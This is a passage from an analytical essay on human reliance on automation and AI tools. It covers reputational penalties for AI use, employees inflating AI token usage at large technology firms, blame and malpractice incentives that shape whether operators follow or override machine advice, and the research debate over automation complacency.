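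Clinicians may have good reasons to doubt a colleague who lets generative AI take the lead, especially since the participants rated such tools only slightly above the middle of the scale for ensuring accuracy. Marking down a physician who decides independently and then checks the decision with AI is harder to defend. The participants were volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000 people, so they may not be typical even of their own hospitals.

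*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments on office work with more than 4,400 people, which Dolan (2025) describes in detail in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. People who imagined using generative AI at work expected others to consider them lazier, less competent and easier to replace than if they had used another tool. In another experiment, 1,215 people read about employees who got help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody. They rated the employees who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than the rest, regardless of the employee's age, gender or occupation.

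The penalty depended, however, on who was hiring and what the job was. In one experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and were paid according to the performance of the person they chose. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it either, while those who often used AI were more likely to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the last experiment, the penalty disappeared when the job was a digital task well suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails. AI users seemed slightly better suited to that job.

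Reif told Dolan that the evaluators in these experiments knew nothing else about the employees, and that the effects might be weaker among people who already work together. Almog's reassuring message was a partial test of that idea, and there was no sign of a weaker effect.

The clearest disagreement over whether using AI makes people look less competent comes from studies of software engineers. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, found that engineers reviewing identical code rated its author 9% less competent if they believed the author had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. But Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, found no penalty among 447 engineers at Microsoft. Each reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's AI use and seniority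 (junior or very senior).

The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, and the results rule out a penalty as large as the one in the earlier experiment. Butler and colleagues think familiarity explains the difference. Almost 98% of their participants used AI to write code, compared with 41% at the Chinese company where the earlier experiment took place, and there the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who did not use AI themselves. Some of the Microsoft engineers may not have noticed the label, which was part of a short message accompanying the code. At least some did, since the engineers were more likely to mention AI in their comments when the label said the author had used it.

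Engineers rated the same code lower for quality, readability and security when they thought a junior colleague had written it, and they considered its author less skilful. If juniors are assumed to be less skilful, they may have more reason to prove themselves by disagreeing with a machine. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a paper on freelancers, cites research suggesting that novices are also penalised more for appearing to use AI, while experienced workers can sometimes present it as a sign of sophistication. Butler and colleagues, however, found that the AI label had no more effect on ratings of juniors than on ratings of seniors.

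Most of these studies examine how people judge someone who uses AI, rather than whether the fear of being judged makes people reject it. The two questions differ because a worker can also use AI and hide it, as *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* reports many do. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), participants whose work an AI would assess used outside help twice as often as those whose work a person would assess. Participants may have expected a person to disapprove of the help, or thought an AI was less likely to notice it. A reputational penalty should cause the most disuse where software records every recommendation and override, as in Almog's experiment.

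The effect on reputation can also change as a technology spreads. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that AI use reveals less about a person as it becomes standard practice. In Reif and colleagues' experiment, managers who used AI heavily already counted daily use in a candidate's favour. An operator who wants to look competent to such a manager has a reason to accept the machine's advice even when overriding it would be better.

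## Using the machine to please superiors or avoid blame

Superiors who admire the use of AI give their staff a reason to use it even where it doesn't help. Operators may also rely on a machine to avoid blame, if others judge them more harshly for wrongly overriding it than for following it when it is wrong.

### Tokenmaxxing

In 2026, employees at several large technology companies ran AI tools on needless tasks to raise their usage figures, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Tokens are the pieces of text that language models process, and heavy use can be expensive.

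In 2025, Meta's chief people officer told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" the following year. An employee then built "Claudeonomics", a leaderboard named after Anthropic's model Claude. It drew on the usage of more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the top 250 titles such as "Token Legend". They used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026). The top user's 281 billion tokens would have cost more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. The news site The Information reported on the leaderboard on April 6, 2026, and the employee took it down within two days. Meta said it had not asked for this.

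In *The Pulse*, a newsletter on the software industry, Gergely reported hearing from engineers at Meta that many colleagues were running agents that achieved little or nothing. One engineer said that careless AI-written code seemed to have caused some outages. Gergely estimated that the tokens Meta used that month would cost $900 million at list prices, and perhaps $100 million or more after the discounts Meta probably gets.

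The Financial Times reported on May 12, in *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*, that some Amazon employees were giving needless work to MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating AI agents, to raise their usage scores. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and had begun tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards. It had told staff that token statistics would not count in performance evaluations, but several employees believed that managers were watching the figures anyway.

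They had some reason to doubt the assurance, since managers could still see each person's statistics. Even a small doubt makes it worthwhile to inflate them. Suppose an employee sees a 5% chance that low usage will cost them a $10,000 bonus. Removing that risk is worth $500 to them, while a pointless task takes a minute to set up and Amazon pays for the tokens. The freelancers in Almog's experiment used AI less when an evaluator could see how often they relied on it. Amazon's staff apparently also wanted to look good to the people watching, but they used AI more because they expected heavy use to be judged favourably.

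### What the companies changed

Amazon shut down the leaderboard, KiroRank, in May. A spokesperson told Business Insider's *Amazon Shuts Down AI Leaderboard After Employee ‘Tokenmaxxing’* (2026) that a group of employees had created it informally and that it was never meant to promote AI use for its own sake. The official announcement gave a different reason, that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Employees interviewed for 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated* suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. One admitted to cheating after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough.

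On October 27, Amazon published new guidance for its engineers in a memo, which Terkowitz (2026) introduced in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. In the memo, Amazon's engineering leaders called token counts and similar measures "deeply flawed" and warned against treating them as targets. They added that if AI tools don't help with an engineer's work, this is "a finding, not a failing", which the engineer should document and take to a manager.

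The leaders kept the measures, though. They wrote that usage still correlated well with the results that matter, and that people who were not adopting AI were "falling behind". Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that they told managers to find out why the lightest users weren't using AI effectively and whether the heaviest users were delivering correspondingly more. They did not say whether usage counts in formal reviews or promotions. Amazon has also adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code.

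An Amazon engineer therefore still has a reason to stay out of the bottom tenth, but being in the top tenth without results is no longer safe. The safest position may be slightly above the middle. According to Gergely, engineers at Salesforce could look up any colleague's spending, and many were already using the figures to aim just above average.

Meta changed course more sharply. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had said that his best engineer was spending as much as his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive", and had urged "No limit". The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing* reports that he later told staff in a memo that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind". In June, Meta told about 6,000 employees that it was building a system to track spending in real time, set budgets and send alerts about unusual increases.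 The budgets are due to start in 2027.

Other companies have begun to limit AI use too. AT&T restricted some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). Limits stop the waste but can lead to disuse, because an engineer who wants to look thrifty may do a task by hand even when the AI would do it better and more cheaply.

### The managers' case

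Managers had a legitimate reason to push for heavy use. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, worried about the incentives at Amazon but told Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, that most people won't try something new without an incentive. A developer who tried an AI tool in 2024, found it poor and never went back would have a badly outdated opinion of it by 2026. Pressure to use the tool again could correct this appraisal error when the developer had no other reason to reconsider.

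A company could also come out ahead by tolerating some waste. Suppose an engineer spends the equivalent of a salary on tokens and produces five times as much as before, and that each unit of output is worth what the company used to pay for it. The extra output is worth four salaries and costs one, for a net gain of three. That would cover three colleagues who each spent the same amount on tokens and gained nothing. But Bosworth was describing his best engineer, so we can't infer much from his figures about what the average engineer would gain from the same budget.

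Amazon's claim that usage correlates with results has a similar weakness. The best engineers may be the first to find good uses for AI, in which case making others use more of it won't make them equally productive. And a correlation measured before employees started inflating their usage figures may not hold afterward. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

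Shopify seems to have got the benefit of a leaderboard with less waste. It built one in 2025 to encourage developers to try AI tools, and later renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asks the biggest spenders how they are using the tokens, and the company automatically cuts off access when someone's spending jumps within a day. Gergely thinks these conversations would have exposed any tokenmaxxing. The evidence comes mainly from Thawar, who has an interest in the scheme's success, but asking people how they used the tokens is an obvious remedy that the other leaderboards lacked.

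### Misuse or compliance?

An engineer at Microsoft told Gergely about inflating their AI usage figures to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asked AI questions that the documentation already answered, which took ten times as long as looking up the answers. They also had AI build prototypes of features they had no plans to work on, then threw the prototypes away. They gave tasks to an agent even when doing them by hand would have been much faster, and watched it fail.

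The discarded prototypes are wasteful, but "overreliance" is a poor word for them because nobody relied on them. Giving real work to an agent that is likely to fail is misuse in the ordinary sense, assuming Microsoft wanted the work done. It is also an intent error by Cornelius's definition. Feedback about the agent's accuracy would not correct it, because the engineer already knew the agent was worse.

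But if the company's real objective was high usage, the same behaviour was compliance. Salesforce came closest to setting this objective when it gave engineers a desktop tool showing a minimum expected spend, at one point $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor, another coding tool. Some engineers reached the minimum by asking the tools for software they would never ship. An engineer who refused to waste the money risked being flagged.

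Amazon developers who left agents running on pointless tasks have a weaker claim to have been following instructions, because they could have met the weekly target by using AI once a week for something useful. Those who wanted to climb a leaderboard were pursuing status. The claim is stronger for developers who did it after a manager complained about their low usage, although the manager presumably hoped for useful work.

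One long-serving Meta engineer suspected that usage itself was the goal, because records of engineers working with AI could help train Meta's next coding model. If so, even some of the wasted sessions may have served the company's purpose, but Bosworth's later memo is evidence against this.

Most managers probably wanted better software and treated AI usage as a sign of progress towards it. By that standard, the needless tasks wasted the company's money, and employees could see that. The tasks were also a predictable response to what managers chose to measure. Jake Paul, an analyst quoted by the human-resources association SHRM, said that once AI use affects pay, putting on a show of it is "the rational employee response". Paul accepts companies asking whether employees have adopted AI but opposes judging performance by tokens used.

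### When following is the safer mistake

Fear of blame can make an operator defer to a machine that is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the operator is right 90% of the time and the aid 80%, with independent errors. They disagree in 26% of cases. The operator is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements and the aid in the other 8, so an operator who only wants correct answers should override the aid.

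Suppose that superiors assign one unit of blame for wrongly following the aid and *k* units for wrongly overriding it. Over those 26 disagreements, an operator who always follows the aid is wrong 18 times and receives 18 units of blame, while one who always overrides it is wrong 8 times and receives 8*k* units. Always following therefore brings less blame whenever *k* is greater than 18/8, or 2.25. If *k* is 3, an operator who switches from always overriding to always following receives 18 units of blame instead of 24, but accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

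This threshold is the same as for an operator who overrides a better machine to earn credit, but with the two accuracies swapped. Here too, it rises to 6 if the operator and the machine are wrong in the same 8% of cases.

Operators can usually tell which of their judgements are stronger. If a wrong override brings *k* times as much blame as wrongly following the machine, an operator trying to minimise blame should override only when the chance of being right exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). That threshold is 50% when *k* is 1 and 75% when *k* is 3. With a moderate penalty for wrong overrides, operators will therefore still override when they are confident but follow the machine when they are in doubt, which may be when the organisation most needs a second opinion.

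The penalty need not be written down. An override makes the decision the operator's own, and if it goes wrong, the machine's correct answer may be on record as evidence that the mistake was avoidable. An operator who follows bad advice can blame the machine and the employer who installed it. *k* should also reflect the chance that anyone notices the error. If the software logs every override but nobody reviews the cases in which operators agreed with it, overriding can still be riskier for them even when superiors punish both kinds of error equally.

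### How jurors judge doctors

Doctors face this problem in public, because a jury may have to decide whether they were negligent. Some legal scholars predicted that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because it favours standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested that prediction in March 2020 with about 2,000 US adults, of whom 1,356 remained after exclusions, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

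Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg), and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

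In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, while in the United States a jury usually decides. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

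| Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In the 2020 experiment, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 1.22 points lower if the AI had advised a different dose, although the treatment and the harm were the same. The difference was also 1.22 points for a doctor who gave the nonstandard dose. Keeping to standard care raised the score by 0.68 points. Participants evidently considered both standard care and the AI's advice, and gave more weight to the advice.

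The AI's advice made much less difference to Americans in the repeat, only 0.42 points for either dose. Familiarity with AI's mistakes might explain the drop, but the later participants also answered a differently worded question and had to imagine being jurors in a lawsuit. For the German physicians, the AI's support made little difference to the standard dose (0.24 points) and more to the nonstandard one (0.76), but these estimates are imprecise because only 248 physicians took part.

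Both teams found that doctors protect themselves by accepting an AI's advice to give standard care. When the AI advised something unusual, Tobia and colleagues found a small advantage in accepting the advice, whereas Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference in any of their three groups. Neither result supports the prediction that doctors would be safer rejecting unusual advice.

### How jurors judge radiologists

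Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 US adults, acting as mock jurors, a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and varied what an AI had found. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, 50.0% of participants judged the radiologist liable, compared with 72.9% when the AI had flagged it. For the cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%. These results come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by AZmed, a company that sells such software.

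These percentages allow a rough estimate of *k*. A radiologist who wrongly dismissed the AI's finding was 1.46 times as likely to be held liable for the bleed as one who missed it along with the AI, and 1.24 times as likely for the cancer, both well below 2.25. A radiologist who cared only about these verdicts should still override when more than about 59% sure of being right about a bleed, or 55% sure about a cancer. Jurors' attitudes alone would therefore change only close decisions. The estimate is rough because participants judged a radiologist who missed something the AI also missed, which isn't quite the same as seeing it and then deferring to the AI.

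Actual radiologists may feel more pressure than this. Being sued is unpleasant even for a doctor who wins, and a doctor deciding whether to settle may care more about how bad an override would look than about the exact odds of losing. Grayson Baird, who worked on the research, told Radiology Business in *Medical malpractice and AI* that radiologists are under pressure to go along with AI because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". The experiments measured how observers assign blame, but not whether doctors change their decisions to avoid it.

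Adding AI can also expose a radiologist to additional blame. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing an abnormality that AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI. A hospital that installs a good detector may improve care while increasing the legal risk for every radiologist who sometimes disagrees with it.

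Radiologists can reduce their legal risk without always agreeing with the machine. In a 2026 follow-up that used the same hypothetical case, nearly 75% of mock jurors found that a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once had failed in the duty of care. The figure fell to 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice, although the mistake and the harm were the same. A second review may catch real errors, but a radiologist worried about lawsuits has a reason to do one even when it is very unlikely to find anything, which takes time away from other patients.

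### Where liability favours overriding

Fear of liability doesn't always make doctors follow the machine. The mock jurors in Bernstein's experiment all judged cases of a missed abnormality, and a needless follow-up scan is much less likely to end in court than a missed cancer. So when a radiologist and the AI disagree, the radiologist is legally safer reporting an abnormality, whichever of them found it. This leads to the policy of reporting a target if either the operator or the aid does, which suits cases where a miss is far worse than a false alarm. In other cases, it puts patients through unnecessary tests.

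Knowing how often the AI is wrong also makes people less likely to blame a radiologist for overriding it. When Bernstein and colleagues told participants that half of the AI's positive findings were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for dismissing a correct warning of a brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. This was about the same share as when the AI had also missed the bleed. A hospital that records how often its AI is wrong therefore gives its radiologists evidence they can use in their defence and a better basis for their decisions.

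Doctors also have to consider how likely each choice is to cause harm, as Tobia and colleagues point out. Suppose a doctor thinks the AI's recommended dose would harm 10% of patients like this one, and an alternative only 3%. Suppose also that, if harm occurs, a jury is twice as likely to blame a doctor who overrode the AI as one who followed it. Overriding the AI is still legally safer, because 3% × 2 is less than 10%. Following the AI would protect the doctor better only if blame were more than 3.3 times as likely after an override.

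The law is unsettled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that a clinician could be liable for following an incorrect recommendation and also for rejecting a correct one. It also reports that the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. The review supports a proposal that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice. Such a record might lower *k*, because it would let a court judge an override by what the clinician knew at the time. However, clinicians might learn to choose whichever option is easier to justify in writing.

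### The Shady Grove collision

Some organisations don't let operators choose whether to use automation. In January 1996, during a snowstorm, a Washington Metro train under automatic control failed to stop at the platform at Shady Grove, the Maryland end of the Red Line. It struck an empty train standing on the same track, and the operator died.

In its 1996 accident report, the NTSB attributed the probable cause to Metro's management and board. They had required automatic operation in all weather without fully understanding the limits of the control system, and had not allowed controllers and supervisors to use their own judgement about safety. They had also failed to enforce a ban on parking spare trains on the track that incoming trains used.

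Operators can be blamed under a rule like this for correct overrides as well as wrong ones. An operator who took manual control without permission and stopped safely would still have broken the rule, and nobody could have known for certain that there would otherwise have been a collision. Following the rule exposes the operator to blame only if there is an accident.

The fault at Shady Grove was the managers', and it is better described as abuse than as misuse by the operator. Misuse means overreliance, which implies that the operator could have relied on the automation less. Parasuraman and Riley observe that abuse tends to "define the operator's roles as by-products of the automation". The operator at Shady Grove was there to deal with what the automation could not handle, but lacked the authority to do so.

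Tokenmaxxing lies somewhere between abuse and misuse. Engineers could refuse to waste tokens, and employees built both Meta's leaderboard and Amazon's. But managers expected employees to use AI, and at some companies they tracked that use without checking what it produced. Managers are responsible for the waste this caused, even though engineers typed the prompts.

### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system over which that operator had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, she writes, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system and the reputation of those who built it.

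Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a control-room light led operators to think a valve had closed when it was stuck open. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. Both crews made serious mistakes, but Elish objects to accounts that focus on those mistakes and neglect how the system made them likely.

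The experiments with mock jurors fit part of this argument. Half of the participants held the radiologist liable for the brain bleed even when the AI had missed it too, so sharing an error with a machine is far from a complete defence, but agreeing with the AI reduced the blame. Since participants were judging the doctor, their answers can't show how they would have divided responsibility among the doctor, the hospital and the software company.

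Official investigators don't always blame the operator closest to the accident. The NTSB held Metro's management responsible for the Shady Grove train collision, but it listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the causes of the *Royal Majesty* grounding. The difference is defensible because the ship's officers were free to check their position by other means, while the train operator had been refused permission to switch to manual control. Elish's cases show how blame can fall on people with little control, but she chose them as illustrations, so they cannot show how often this happens.

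Operators who expect to be blamed for a machine's failures have a reason to avoid it when its use is optional. If they have to use it, they have a reason to follow it in ways they can document. Telling them to trust the machine more, or less, would leave both reasons in place. An employer could do more by giving operators clear authority to override the machine and judging each override on what the operator could have known at the time.

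## Relying on the machine to save effort and attention

Checking a machine takes time and attention, and if the machine is reliable, nearly every check finds nothing wrong. Operators therefore have a reason to skip checks even when they aren't trying to impress anyone or avoid blame. Whether skipping them is misuse depends on what else the operators could have done with their attention and how much harm a missed fault would do.

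### When a check is worth its cost

An operator should check a piece of automated work when

chance of a fault × chance that the check catches it × loss averted > cost of the check.

Suppose one item in 1,000 has a fault, a check finds 80% of faults, and each check costs $3 in time and effort. If a missed fault costs $2,000, a check is worth 0.001 × 0.8 × $2,000, or $1.60, and the operator should skip it. If a missed fault costs $20,000, a check is worth $16 and the operator should make it. Checking breaks even when a missed fault costs $3,750.

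Suppose the loss is $20,000 but the operator bears only a tenth of it, perhaps through a smaller bonus, while the $3 is entirely the operator's own effort. A check again saves the operator only $1.60 on average, less than the effort it takes, although it averts an average of $16 in total losses. An operator who checks nothing may understand the odds perfectly but is still misusing the machine by the employer's standard.

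Operators check less than their employer would want when they bear a smaller share of the loss from errors than of the effort of checking. An operator who bore a tenth of both would make the same choice as the employer. Operators are most likely to neglect checking when it competes with something managers count, such as the number of items finished in a shift.

Checks also vary in thoroughness. Suppose a quick glance costs 50 cents and catches 30% of faults. With $20,000 at stake, the glance is worth $6 to the employer and the full check is worth $16, so the employer wants the full check. The glance is worth only 60 cents to an operator who bears a tenth of the loss, which just covers its cost. The employer will see an operator who looks at every item but still misses 70% of the faults.

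Some checks aren't worth making, however little effort they take. The hourly chart plots on the *Royal Majesty* had almost no chance of exposing the GPS fault, so they were worth almost nothing, however valuable the ship was.

Other checks take little effort and are obviously worthwhile, yet people still skip them. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an American Airlines Boeing 757 descending through a mountain valley towards Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew typed part of a navigational beacon's code into the flight computer and picked the first match it listed, which was the beacon at Bogotá, several dozen miles behind them. The aircraft began to turn towards it and soon crashed into a mountain. Checking the beacon's location would probably have taken seconds, but picking the first item had become a habit, and people acting from habit don't consider whether a check is worth making.

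The checking rule also means that making a machine more reliable can leave customers with almost as many faulty items as before. With $20,000 at stake, a $3 check stops being worthwhile once faults are rarer than about one in 5,300. If one item in 1,000 is faulty and the operator checks them all, two faults get through in every 10,000 items. If engineers then make the machine more than five times as reliable, cutting the fault rate to one in 5,400, a sensible operator stops checking, and about 1.9 faults get through. The organisation is still better off, because the average cost of checks and faults together falls from $7 an item to about $3.70, but nearly all of the gain is saved effort. An investigator who traced one of the remaining faults would find that the operator had stopped checking, and might well call that operator complacent.

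### Monitoring with other things to do

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiments on how people monitor automation. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine detected 87.5% of malfunctions throughout for some participants and 56.25% for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes.

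After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability alternated. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, this over-reliance appeared whether the constant reliability was high or low. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

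The checking rule predicts the contrast between one task and several. An operator with nothing else to do gives up almost nothing by looking at the system display, but one who is also tracking a target may lose it during each look.

The effect of constant reliability is harder to explain as a sensible way to save effort. The better routine missed two of every 16 malfunctions and the worse one missed seven, so a look at the display was three and a half times as likely to reveal a missed malfunction with the worse routine. People who rationed their attention well should have watched the worse routine most, the alternating one less and the better one least, but the alternating group outperformed both of the others. In a 1997 follow-up, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman suggested that all the groups may have started with equal trust and that the fluctuations then made the alternating group more sceptical.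 If so, the poor monitoring in the constant groups was at least partly an appraisal error. A change every ten minutes might also simply keep people alert. Making the failures more conspicuous did not improve monitoring.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Eighty undergraduates completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each, using a joystick to track a target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced the events and recommended a response, but it stayed silent for six events and gave a wrong recommendation for another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right.

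People using the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag. People without an aid missed 0.18 of the same events. The aided participants also followed 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, although the correct information was on the screen.

Overrating the aid can't explain this, because participants estimated that it had announced 81% of events when it had actually announced 94%. Their estimate gave them more reason to watch the gauges than the true figure would have. The aided participants tracked the target no better than the others and reported working just as hard, so any attention they saved had no visible benefit. Perhaps they used it in some way that the experiment didn't measure, or perhaps they had none to spare.

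Even so, the aided participants did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and lost about 6 on the 12 that it got wrong. But if mistakes on those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as mistakes on the other 88, the aid would do more harm than good. That is quite possible in a real cockpit, where the failures that automation doesn't signal may be the most dangerous.

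Attention can also lapse without a decision to save effort. In an experiment described by UC Santa Barbara, Schooler, who studies the mind, and Casner, an aviation psychologist and pilot, asked 16 commercial jet pilots to monitor a routine simulated flight while automation steered and navigated. Schooler called long, uninterrupted monitoring "draining". Interruptions broke the monotony but caused lapses too, and the pilots' minds also wandered when nothing interrupted them. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people with a single task monitored efficiently, but that efficiency might not last through a long flight.

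Designers can try to make checking easier by showing operators more of what the automation is doing, but this may have the opposite effect. In 2026, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory had 24 aviators perform four sessions of simulated flight tasks, some with a more transparent display. The researchers expected the transparent display to reduce mental workload, but it increased workload. Extra information takes effort to read, so a display meant to encourage checking can make each check take more effort.

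Records from ordinary work seldom show how often people check the machine. The hospital records that Goldsmith-Pinkham studied, for example, show that radiologists agreed with an AI more over time, but not whether they had stopped checking it. To measure checking, a researcher needs to record where people look, for instance with eye tracking, as the USAARL team did.

### Leaving the work to a teammate

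People often work less hard in a group than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Dzindolet and colleagues treat an operator and an automated aid as a team of two and explain over-reliance with Shepperd's expectancy-value theory of loafing. In this theory, effort depends on how necessary people think their contribution is (expectancy), how likely they think the group's success is to lead to a good outcome (instrumentality), and how much they value that outcome after allowing for the work it takes (outcome value).

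Experiments on human groups support parts of the theory. In 1982, Harkins and Petty asked people to think of uses for an object, alone or in groups of nine. People in groups produced fewer ideas each than people working alone when the object was a knife, but not when it was a detached doorknob, presumably because the harder task made each person feel needed. Shepperd later varied the chance that good work would be rewarded. Some participants had a 7 in 10 chance of a reward, while others had to be in one of the best four groups out of 40 and then win a lottery, which gave them a 1 in 200 chance. Participants with the lower chance performed worse, even though they estimated their chances at about 1 in 4.

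According to Dzindolet and colleagues, operators who think the aid is more reliable than they are will feel dispensable and make less effort. Fatigue, boredom and other tasks also reduce effort by making it harder. Switching between manual and automatic control takes effort too, which encourages operators to stay with whichever they started with and so can either increase or decrease their reliance on automation.

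The simple checking rule leaves out instrumentality. In the example of the 1-in-1,000 fault and the $3 check, suppose that catching a fault earns the operator a $5,000 bonus, but only if a manager notices, which happens half the time. The check is then worth 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.5 × $5,000, or $2, to the operator, who skips it. If the manager noticed every catch, the check would be worth $4 and the operator would do it. The employer could get more checking by keeping better records, without changing the machine or anyone's opinion of it.

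Anonymity is a common cause of loafing in human groups, but Dzindolet and colleagues don't expect it to matter much here, because other people can usually identify and evaluate what the operator did. That seems wrong for checking, because unless someone records the check, a careful one that finds nothing leaves the same trace as no check.

It is also unclear how much over-reliance comes from reduced motivation. As evidence for the theory, Dzindolet and colleagues cite the 1993 finding that people over-relied on automation only when they had two other tasks. But even operators who try their hardest can't look at two displays at once, so the same finding would appear without loafing. Skitka's aided participants said they had tried as hard as everyone else. Their answers don't support the theory, though people may not notice or admit that they are loafing.

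### The dispute over complacency

Neville Moray argued that researchers can show complacency only by finding that operators check their displays less often than is optimal. A missed signal doesn't prove complacency, because an operator with several displays to watch can divide attention perfectly and still miss something.

In Skitka's simulation, gauges returned to normal after ten seconds in the red zone. Suppose an operator's other tasks made one brief look every 20 seconds the best schedule. An operator who followed that schedule perfectly would still miss half of these events. Someone who looked every 40 seconds would miss three-quarters of them, and only the extra quarter would be evidence of complacency.

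Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated the best pattern of looking for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. In their model, this pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. They applied the model to data from an earlier experiment and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others but became more efficient over time. Complacency should grow as a machine proves reliable, so these people seem to have been learning rather than relaxing.

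Bagheri and Jamieson's result also shows that judgments of complacency depend on how a researcher defines optimal checking. The simple checking rule requires more checks of a less reliable machine, but their model doesn't. Two observers could therefore agree on where and when an operator looked and still disagree about whether the operator was complacent.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made a more general criticism, with complacency as their main example. They argued that the term replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things researchers can measure. For example, an investigator who blames a missed warning on complacency, with no other evidence of it, has only renamed the miss. Dekker and Hollnagel added that no observation could refute such an explanation, and that people stretch it to cover situations it was never meant for.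 They wanted the field to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on what operators do.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 by defending the related concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (an operator's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next). They pointed to many experiments in which researchers had measured these concepts through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, separately from task performance. They also rejected the claim that the concepts could not be falsified.

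This answer works well for trust, since an experimenter can find that trust is high and performance is fine, or that trust doesn't predict use at all, as Ranes and colleagues did with Army aviators. It works less well for complacency, which many researchers define partly by poor performance. Moray's standard defends the concept of complacency better, because a researcher can measure how often an operator looks without knowing whether the operator missed anything. In Bagheri and Jamieson's analysis, for example, the data counted against complacency. But under this standard, the word describes a shortfall in looking without explaining it. The operator may have misjudged the machine, had too much else to do, or not cared enough about the loss.

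These causes need different remedies. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. But the kind of practice can matter a good deal, as the US Army discovered with an air defence system.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

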